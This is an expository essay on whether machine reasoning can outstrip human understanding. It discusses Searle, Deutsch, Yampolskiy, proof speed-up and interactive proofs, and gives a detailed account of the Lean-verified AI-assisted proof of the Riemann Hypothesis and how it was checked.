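A clerk who began in about 2400 BC would be finishing her first token now, and a 500-token answer would take her 2.2 million years. If all eight billion people alive shared the work evenly, they would need about 18 seconds per token, but only if passing numbers around took no time and nobody had to wait for anyone else's results. Even one mistake per billion operations would put 140 mistakes into each token.

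By the definitions used so far, the steps of a current language model are beyond people in practice but not in principle. The same would be true of a superintelligence that ran on digital computers. (Theorists have described "hypercomputers" that could do more than any Turing machine, but nobody has built one.)

### Does carrying out the steps bring understanding?

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but uses a rulebook to write replies that pass for a Chinese speaker's, although he understands none of them. Searle used this example to argue that running a program doesn't make a computer understand Chinese. Many critics reject that conclusion, often by saying that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but few think the man himself does.

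The clerk is in the same position as the man. Following an effective method requires no insight, so it needn't produce any. Like the clerks who could vouch for every multiplication behind Lucie's credit score, this clerk may be able to vouch for every step and still have no idea why the model gave its answer.

With unlimited time, the clerk could change one number, run the calculation again and see whether the answer changed. She could also look for patterns and write down guesses about them. This could eventually lead her to understand the calculation, but only if there is an explanation to find and a person could grasp it.

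David Deutsch thinks that people can understand anything that any other being can, and he calls them "universal explainers" for this reason. He starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough memory and time. He thinks that human brains are universal in this sense and that creating explanations is a kind of computation. He concludes that another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and that people can add to both with notebooks and machines.

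The argument is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding something. The clerk can run any program, but she may understand nothing about what it does. Deutsch could answer that she is only running it on paper, and that she would understand if she learned to think that way herself. That may be right, but it assumes she could learn to, and Turing's work doesn't show that people can learn every way of thinking. A defender of cognitive closure could accept all of Turing's mathematics and still hold that human brains can't grasp some concepts.

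David Deutsch claims that people can understand anything that can be explained. The history of science gives him some support, since people have learned many theories that once seemed impossible to grasp, but we might not notice what we were missing. His claim is a reasonable conjecture that mathematics neither proves nor refutes, and it doesn't cover facts that have no explanation. If the shortest account of a fact is a list of a trillion numbers with no pattern, a machine can store the list, but it doesn't understand the fact any better than we do.

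### Yampolskiy's arguments for a limit

Roman Yampolskiy offers several arguments for the opposite view. One starts from how computer scientists rank imaginary machines by their memory. The lowest in the ranking, the finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. Suppose an automaton with ten states has to check that every opening bracket in a line of text has a closing one. The line may begin with anything from zero to ten opening brackets, which makes eleven cases. With only ten states, the automaton must end up in the same state for two of those cases, perhaps three brackets and seven. It will then treat them alike, although one needs three closing brackets and the other seven. Machines higher in the ranking have memory they can use to keep count, and the Turing machine, at the top, has an unlimited tape.

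Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will be unable to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations, much as a simple automaton is unable to match brackets. He says people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, whereas a machine might hold a trillion. He also cites work that models the computation people do in practice as far weaker than a Turing machine's.

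But the automaton fails however long it runs, because it has nowhere to write a tally, whereas a person can keep one. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that people and superintelligent systems are not in the same class, "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are." He also says that the machine's memory would be finite, so it would not belong to a higher class than a person with a notebook, but would only have much more memory. The argument therefore supports a limit in practice, which the clerk's 4,400 years already make plausible, but not a limit in principle. Even in practice, failing to check brackets, which is a yes-or-no task, isn't the same as failing to understand an explanation.

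Yampolskiy also argues that some decisions can't be explained even in principle. To be useful, he says, an explanation must be simpler than the whole model while losing nothing relevant to the decision. That makes it a kind of lossless compression, like a zip file. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so any lossless method will fail to shorten at least one string of each length. His example is a network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant to make a decision. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that contributed.

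The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that some strings can't be compressed, not that any particular decision is like one of those strings. An explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the model. "You would have got the loan if you had earned £3,000 more" can be completely accurate without mentioning the other 98 facts. In Yampolskiy's own example of an ideal explanation, a chess program explains why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. This proves the move right without describing how the program found it. He could fairly reply that people sometimes need to know how a program reached its decision, for instance to check whether a lender's model used race. Whether that question has a short, accurate answer depends on the model.

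Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has some truths it cannot prove. He treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He grants that this mapping might not preserve what the decisions are about. In any case, neither a person nor a machine can prove a truth that is unprovable in the system they both use.

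Being unable to comprehend a decision is different from being unable to predict it. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) contains a short proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. The clerk is a counterexample, because with unlimited time she could predict every decision by rote, without being clever. The conclusion is probably still right in practice. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but people could still study the moves afterwards.

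### Proofs that are long in one system and short in another

A machine would have an advantage if it reasoned in a stronger system than ours. In 1936 Gödel stated that moving to a stronger system can enormously shorten the proofs of some theorems that the weaker system can already prove. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of this claim. The claim concerns a series of systems in which first-order arithmetic deals with numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, and so on. There is no limit to how much shorter some proofs can become from one system to the next.

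A standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Let G be the sentence "G has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

1. Suppose G had such a short proof. Then G would be false, and Peano arithmetic could show this by checking the proof. It would prove both G and its denial.
2. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, G has no short proof, which makes G true.
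3. Peano arithmetic can still prove G, by going through every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of G. This takes more than a googolplex symbols.
4. Steps 1 and 2 take only a few lines, but they assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which it can't prove about itself. Adding that assumption as an axiom makes a short proof available.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, used the proof assistant Lean to check a more general result. Take any sentence that a theory of this kind can't prove, and add it as an axiom. Then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a theorem of the old theory for which

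f(size of the smallest proof with the new axiom) < size of the smallest proof without it

The size of a proof is measured here by the number that encodes it. Some true sentences have proofs in the theory, but none that a person could in practice write down or even read.

A sentence about its own proofs may seem contrived. Buss gave a second proof of Gödel's claim that avoids such sentences, and the logician George Boolos found an ordinary-looking inference that shows the same effect. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, state it in abstract symbols, but it is easier to follow with whole numbers:

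- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- The number 1 has property D.
- If a number has property D, so does the next number.
- Therefore f(5, 5) has property D.

The function f grows extremely fast. f(1, 5) is 10 and f(2, 5) is 32, but f(3, 5) is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. The obvious way to prove the conclusion is to show that 1 has D, so 2 has D, so 3 has D, and so on up to f(5, 5). Each step is an application of modus ponens that a child could follow, but there are more steps than atoms in the universe.

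The short proof uses sets and three definitions. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and the number after each of its members. A number is reachable if every inductive set contains it. A number x is good if f(x, y) is reachable whenever y is reachable. By the second rule, 1 is good, because adding 2 to a reachable number gives another reachable number. By the third rule, if x is good, so is x + 1. Applying this four times shows that 5 is good. Since 5 is also reachable, f(5, 5) is reachable. The numbers with property D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property D.

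This proof fits in a paragraph because it generalises over all sets of numbers, which first-order logic can't do. Boolos's result about the long proof applies to first-order systems that don't allow intermediate lemmas. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, argue that allowing lemmas wouldn't help, because the lemma needed is about all properties and first-order logic can't express it.

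The 2022 experiments show how much depends on having the right concept. Theorem-proving programs for higher-order logic couldn't solve the problem unaided. When the researchers supplied two definitions, including that of an inductive set, several programs found the lemmas and produced short proofs. With a single combined definition, one program solved the problem in a few milliseconds.

So a machine with a stronger system or a better definition could settle questions that people without it could never settle in practice. But once the machine states the definition, people can use it too, as readers of the short proof have done. A new axiom is harder to accept than a new definition, because people can't prove it from the old axioms and have to decide whether to believe it. They can still follow what it implies by the usual rules of inference. Speed-up therefore doesn't support the claim that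 a machine's logic would be beyond us. But an enormous machine proof may have no short version, and if it does have one, finding it may take an idea nobody has had.

### More properties than descriptions

The counting argument of Pierucci and colleagues concerns concepts, not proofs. They treat a model's internal state at one point in its computation as a list of activations, and a property as any set of such states. The set of states in which the model is representing Paris would be one property, and an arbitrary collection of states would be another. They then compare the number of properties with the number of descriptions.

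A description is a finite string of symbols, so all the descriptions can go in a numbered list. If activations could take infinitely many values, there would be too many properties to list this way. We can number an endless series of different states and define a property that includes state 1 exactly when the property in description 1 leaves it out, state 2 exactly when the property in description 2 leaves it out, and so on. This property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out. This is Georg Cantor's argument that a set always has more subsets than members.

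Real computers store activations with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of states, and someone could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues note that the difficulty is then the length of the description. With N states there are 2^N properties. Twenty units that are each on or off have 2^20 states, about a million, and so about 2^1,000,000 properties. There are far fewer short descriptions than properties, so fewer than one property in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than the full list, which records a yes or a no for each state. Nearly every property therefore needs about a million bits, about as much as 20,000 words of plain text.

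None of this shows which properties a trained model uses. A library with a million books also has 2^1,000,000 subsets of books, but the librarian uses very few of them to shelve the books, and the size of that number is no reason to think those few are indescribable.

For neural networks, the count even supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a simple unit assigns a weight to each of the twenty on-off units. It adds up the weights of those that are on and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. With 16 bits for each weight and for the threshold, 336 bits describe everything this unit does. It can therefore detect at most 2^336 of the 2^1,000,000 or so properties, and each of them has a description thousands of times shorter than the typical property's. Likewise, any distinction that a large model's later computation draws has a finite description, consisting of the model's weights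 and the program that runs them. A network of modest size can't detect the properties that need a full list.

A short description may still be unintelligible. The 336 bits specify exactly when the unit becomes active, but a person who reads them may have no idea what the unit is for. So a model could have alien concepts even though all the distinctions it makes can be described in this sense. Pierucci and colleagues say that most subsets of states are arbitrary. They count something as a representation only if it tracks some regularity and plays a part in the model's computation.

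### Checking a claim without following how the prover found it

People can sometimes check a reasoner without following its reasoning. Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend has to say whether he swapped them. If the socks were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he has excellent evidence that she can see a difference between the socks, although he still can't see it.

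Computer scientists call an exchange of this kind an interactive proof. A checker with little computing power asks a much more powerful prover random questions, and the prover may be lying. One of the main methods, the sum-check protocol, lets the checker verify a total without adding up the terms itself. Suppose the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y add up to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

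1. The prover adds up the cases for y, leaves x open, and sends the formula 7x + 1. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The formula gives 36, so the prover now has to show that g(5, y) adds up to 36 over y = 0 and y = 1.
3. The prover sends 16y + 10. The checker gets 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 4. The formula gives 74. The checker works out g(5, 4) directly, also gets 74, and accepts the claim.

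A prover who falsely claimed a total of 10 could not send 7x + 1, because that adds up to 9. It might send 8x + 1 instead. But two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the wrong value at almost every number the checker might pick. At x = 5 it gives 41 instead of 36, and the prover then has another false claim to defend. Unless a random pick lands on a crossing point, the checker will find a mismatch when it works out the final value.

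The protocol saves no work with two variables, but with thirty, the total has more than a billion terms and the checker needs only thirty short rounds and one direct calculation. In 1990 Adi Shamir used this method to prove that a fast checker can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it takes astronomically long. The check shows that the answer is almost certainly right, but not how the prover found it, or necessarily why it is right.

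These guarantees require an exactly stated claim, so nobody can run a sum-check on "this is the best way to treat the patient". The sock test is less demanding, and doctors could adapt it for the system that sorts patients by a distinction with no medical name. They could send the system fresh blood samples from the same patients, unnamed and in random order. If it put nearly everyone in the same group as before, the doctors would know that it was detecting something stable in the samples, but not yet whether that was a disease or a sign of which clinic had drawn the blood.

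## Checking a result without following the reasoning: the machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

An interactive proof lets people check a reasoner by asking it random questions. Mathematicians have another method, in which the prover writes out every logical step and a simple program checks each one. In November 2026 they used this method on the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

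On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note announcing that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He released the proof itself as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, rather than as a paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge and Claude had worked on it from 6 October to 16 November. He admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument, and Mint (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

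The proof came earlier than almost anyone expected. According to the newsletter thezvi, forecasters a week before the announcement had expected a proof around 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before it. Few people were surprised that the hypothesis was true, since most mathematicians already believed it.

### The hypothesis in plain words

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. There are 78,498 primes below a million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates 78,628, which is off by 130. The Riemann Hypothesis amounts to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million is at most about 550.

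Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that multiplying together the factors 1/(1 − 1/p^s) for every prime p gives the same function, which is why the function carries information about primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and asked where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

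Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave that grows roughly like x^0.7. At x = 10^20, that is about ten thousand times the square root of x.

Alpöge's files also prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which is the same kind of statement for Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function describe the primes in separate classes, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

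### How a proof kernel works

Lean treats a proof as an object that a program can inspect. A proof of "if it is Sunday, the library is shut" is a function that takes any proof that it is Sunday and returns a proof that the library is shut. Modus ponens is the application of this function to a proof that it is Sunday. A proof that every whole number has some property is a function that takes a number and returns a proof that the number has that property.

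The proof kernel is the small program that checks these objects. If the author applies the library function to a proof that it is Sunday, the kernel works out that the result is a proof that the library is shut, and compares this with what the author claimed to prove. If the author supplies a proof that it is Monday instead, the kernel rejects the step. A long proof consists of a huge number of these applications, nested inside one another.

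People rarely write these objects by hand. They write shorter instructions, and Lean runs programs that build the objects from them. The kernel checks only the finished object, so the check is the same however complicated those programs are, and whether a professor, a search program or a language model produced the proof.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that one computer is checking another's work. It answers that Lean's checker is an older and much more literal kind of software than a language model, and that programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

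### The checks on Alpöge's files

The kernel can check that an object proves a given Lean statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. Suppose a programmer wants to state Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The resulting statement is easy to prove (for example, 10 = 1 + 9), and the kernel would accept the proof.

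Alpöge used the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, rather than writing his own. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). This version is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function other than the trivial ones have real part 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll also proved known facts about Mathlib's zeta function, including that ζ(2) = π²/6, that Euler's product gives the same function, and that there are no zeros with real part 1 or more. These proofs would probably have failed if Mathlib's definition had accidentally described a different function. A problem list at the American Institute of Mathematics had already used the same definition to state the hypothesis, leaving the proof blank.

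A second danger is that the files might assume what they claim to prove. Lean lets authors add axioms, and it lets them write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. But it can also list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, scanned the files and ran this check. As Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports, the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives their names, and in ordinary words they come to this:

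- propext: two statements that imply each other count as the same statement.
- Quot.sound: one may treat equivalent things as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.
- Classical.choice: from the fact that a collection isn't empty, one may pick a member of it.

The logical steps still had to be checked. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, ran them through Lean's kernel again, and then used nanoda, a separately written kernel, to check the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on. He found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks. According to HeadTopics, nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another checker, con-leche, in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its limit on computing steps in five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements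 known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

The day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative jointly stated that they had "full confidence" in the proof. According to Mint, they described two precautions. They ran the checkers on an export containing only definitions and proofs, because Lean source files can run malicious code that might tamper with a check. Also, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

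### What the kernel leaves to people

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but the proof would also fail to settle the question if Mathlib's statement were not the Riemann Hypothesis, or if Lean's axioms contradicted each other, since any statement could then be proved from them. A formal proof that a checker is reliable can't fully rule out such a contradiction, because that proof rests on axioms too. But mathematicians have relied on similar axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, and finding one would cast doubt on far more than this theorem.

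The question about the statement matters more in practice. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that some Lean proofs released by OpenAI had recently turned out to be faulty in what they stated or assumed. A "verified in Lean" label on an unfamiliar theorem therefore means little until people have read the statement and the list of axioms. This is easy for the Riemann Hypothesis because the statement is short and famous.

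These possibilities also make objections easier to judge. On the day of the announcement, a woman who described herself as a physics graduate student claimed to have found a flaw in the proof, and her posts spread widely among people who doubt recent progress in AI. According to *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026), she later wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann", although experts thought everything had held up. To be right, she would need to identify a mismatch in the statement, an extra axiom or an error in the checkers, not just find the argument strange or hard to follow.

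Length matters little to this kind of check, as a comparison with a human manuscript shows. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a draft proof of the hypothesis, about 900 pages long, that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it when the Lean community had finished checking Alpöge's 17 million lines, and thezvi reports that Masullo himself said the draft was far from ready. Specialists know that Alpöge's files contain a proof, although nobody can read them all. They don't yet know whether Masullo's draft does, even though they can read it.

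### How long reading would take

At ten seconds a line:

17,374,215 lines × 10 seconds ≈ 48,260 hours ≈ 6,030 eight-hour days

With 250 working days a year, that is 24 years. Ten seconds is enough to read a line but not to understand a hard one, and a reader who reached the end would have forgotten most of the beginning. A hundred readers could cover the files in about 60 days, but each would have read only a hundredth of the argument, which would put them in the same position as the clerks.

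Newspapers often gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages instead. The figure comes from Alpöge's note, where he wrote that he passed 250,000 pages when he had Claude turn the proof into ordinary prose, and that he decided against posting the result. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he has since apologised for the figure, saying it was a joke. The number of lines is a better measure of scale because anyone can check it by downloading the archive.

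Even the line count measures only the length of a particular text, not how much reasoning the theorem needs. A first draft can be long because its author wrote it in a hurry.

### Which reading the proof supports

The checks show that the proof uses only the kernel's rules and Lean's axioms, which people wrote before Alpöge and Claude began. People sometimes describe the proof as alien, and Singal calls it "alien-seeming", but it is not alien in the sense of following a different logic. Any mathematician can pick a line, look up the definitions behind it, and find out why it follows from earlier lines.

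The case is strong evidence that a machine proof can be too large for people to follow in practice. No one could follow the whole released proof in a reasonable time, although people could in principle follow each step. Whether they can also grasp why the theorem is true depends on the ideas in the proof, and some information is available about its method and concepts.

Alpöge's note describes the argument as a descendant of one by the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's trick uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point, to show that a set of points is small. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a point where it vanishes ten times as ten zeros. If someone can build a polynomial of that degree that vanishes ten times at each point in the set, the set has at most ten points.

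Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing ten times. Alpöge reports that he and Claude imitated this vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, a known operation that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift supplied something like one extra unit of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested using about √X lifts, an idea Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". When X is a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts.

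This looks like an unfamiliar method made from familiar concepts. An outsider can follow the reason for wanting a long chain, and specialists already knew what a theta lift was. Rubinstein's account catalogs the published results that the Lean files use. Bartosz Naskręcki's online map of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), also lists tools number theorists already had, such as Galois representations.

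Elsewhere in the files, among more than a million definitions and theorems, there could still be a concept that much of the proof relies on and that no mathematician would recognise. To find one, someone could look for definitions that many later proofs depend on, try to explain what each is for, and check whether the proof still works without it. The search would succeed only if it found a concept that people had tried and failed to learn, not just a definition with an unhelpful name.

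The files also show only what Claude and Alpöge produced, not how Claude came to suggest √X. It might have reasoned by analogy with Stepanov, tried many lengths and kept the one that worked, or done something in its activations that no one has described. The kernel would accept the same proof in each case. Alpöge's recollections are some evidence about the process, but they come from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude and says that parts of the argument were outside his expertise.

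### Shorter versions and their gaps

Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the proof, "likely immediately". On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a simpler, rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and its more readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein's team checked the compact edition, and six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run.

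The compact edition is 99.6% shorter than the original. At ten seconds a line it would take 26 working days to read, and the readable edition would take 104. Dense lines take longer than padded ones, so these times probably flatter the new versions. Even so, the rewriting shows that most of the original 17 million lines weren't needed. Anyone who had pointed to the length of the first version as a measure of how far Claude's reasoning exceeds ours would have had to withdraw most of the claim five days later. (They could still point out that Claude helped with the shortening.)

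Lean code is hard to learn from at any length, so other mathematicians have tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Naskręcki's map divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well. In outline:

1. Define a running total G(x) over the primes up to x and subtract its expected size, so that only the error remains.
2. Prove the hard estimate. For suitable combinations of such totals, and for any small ε, G(x) stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout some stretches of numbers from Y to Y^(3/2). One such stretch would run from ten thousand to a million, and there are stretches as far out as one likes.
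3. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part above 1/2. It would make the total swing too widely to stay under that ceiling. So there is no such zero.
4. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line where the real part is 1/2. With none to the right of the line there can be none to the left, and all the nontrivial zeros lie on it.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft that he wrote with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann Hypothesis from an inequality of this kind. He then reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses. He proves none of them outright and refers to the Lean files for the missing parts. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the central idea in his account as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, if a whole number is divisible by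 1,000, smaller than 1,000 and not negative, it must be 0.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a note that appeared on 2 December, builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. It gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average over "inert" primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. For example, 3 stays prime when we include the square root of −1, written i, whereas 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Holtz samples the sum only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on) and shows that this loses no zero with real part above 1/2.

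MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reported that Holtz's note fits the central logic of the discovery into six accessible pages. But Holtz states in the abstract that the note does not derive the remaining arithmetic bound. The note is therefore a reduction, which explains why the hypothesis follows if that bound holds.

| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
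| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpöge's Lean files | 17,374,215 lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's readable edition | about 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's compact edition | about 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| Holtz's note | six pages | The remaining arithmetic bound |

The short human accounts are short partly because they omit the hardest part. Leaving it out is normal at first, and other mathematicians can see from the gap where to direct their effort. But these accounts don't show that people now understand the whole proof.

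Root.cz mentions two longer accounts, one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and another of 1,155 pages by Naskręcki. AI systems did much of the writing, and no one had yet completed an independent review. Lean's kernel checks the formal proof but not the English prose, so a model could write a fluent but wrong explanation of a step that is correct in Lean, and a reader would have to compare the two to notice.

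An attempt to extend the result shows why the axiom check matters. On 29 November a group called Axiom Math announced a formal proof for a wider family of zeta functions. The code compiled, but it added three axioms, each meant to express a published theorem. Until somebody confirms that the axioms match those theorems, the extension remains conditional on them.

### OpenAI's weaker theorem

Two months before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, with an ordinary mathematical exposition. Under this hypothesis, the real parts of the zeta function's zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1. OpenAI's manuscript of 30 September gives the number as 7/8. Since the nontrivial zeros come in mirrored pairs, their real parts would then all lie between 1/8 and 7/8. A second manuscript, dated 5 October, gives a weaker bound of 11/12.

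kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, describes how these were received. An unreleased OpenAI model had produced the mathematics, and people had edited the second manuscript to make it more readable. On 22 October the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques had contributed to the work, said that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, and he and others were still going through the argument and its sources. Specialists could follow this proof in the usual way, but after more than two weeks they were less sure of it than the Lean community was of Alpöge's after a day.

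In November XinHang Ji published a version meant to be shorter and easier to read, *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026). It uses the zeta function of the number system that includes i, which is the ordinary zeta function multiplied by a second function that is never infinite. The product is therefore zero wherever the ordinary zeta function is zero, so if the product has no zeros in a region, neither does the ordinary zeta function. Ji replaces the cubic Gauss sums in OpenAI's proof with quartic ones and obtains the boundary 599/600.

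Any boundary below 1 is enough for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, so Ji's version still proves it. Ji's proof is easier to follow, but its theorem is weaker, because a boundary of 599/600 leaves the zeros a much wider strip than 7/8 does. Sernau's rewriting kept Alpöge's theorems unchanged, but it is still in Lean. No one has yet produced a complete proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that is in ordinary mathematical language and short enough to teach.

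### Does a proof need a reader?

Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced all possible maps to nearly two thousand cases that nobody could check by hand, and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check them.

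In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what a proof was. Until then, he said, proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could look over the whole proof and be convinced by it. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who at first proves theorems in the normal way but later just tells his colleagues that he has verified a result whose proof is too long to show them. They come to trust him, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in an argument. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people had better evidence that computers were reliable. He therefore held that knowledge of the theorem depended partly on experience, as knowledge in physics does.

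The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, and isn't part of what makes something a proof. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is.

The Riemann case fits Teller's description better than Tymoczko's. If mathematicians had accepted the hypothesis because Claude said it had found an argument, Claude would have been like Tymoczko's Simon. Instead they made it show every step, and checked the steps with programs that share no code or training with it. They still rely on experience when they trust that the checkers ran correctly, but they also rely on it when they trust a colleague who has refereed a long paper, and colleagues make more mistakes than six kernels that agree.

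Most of the present dispute is about understanding why the hypothesis is true, rather than being sure that it is. Before the announcement, an interviewer asked several mathematicians how they would feel about a Lean-verified proof of the hypothesis that no one could understand, and HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said he would check the formal statement, run several kernels and compare the results, as people later did. If the kernels agreed, he would regard the proof as a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, and he expected researchers to divide it up and study the parts. Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count a 20-billion-token Lean proof that no one could read as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich said he does mathematics because he wants to understand, and would go on to ask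 the machine how it had done it.

Tao observed that a problem can be solved without a conceptually clear explanation of the answer, and gave the four-colour theorem as his example. In the 1990s a new team reduced the number of cases in the proof to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the whole proof with a proof assistant. Both made people more certain of the theorem, but according to Tao there is still no clear conceptual proof.

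The comparison with the four-colour theorem is hard to apply because the obstacle to understanding was different in each proof. Specialists in 1976 understood the strategy of the four-colour proof but couldn't survey its long list of similar cases. When the Riemann proof came out, no one fully understood its central estimate. There may be more to learn from the Riemann proof for that reason, and its first large simplification took five days, compared with about twenty years for the four-colour theorem.

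Some people were much harsher after the announcement. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects reactions from several outlets. Maksym Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville called the release "garbled" and thought that Alpöge should have written a readable account first. The taz opinion piece *KI löst berühmtes Mathe-Rätsel* went further, arguing that a proof is worth nothing until someone has understood and verified it.

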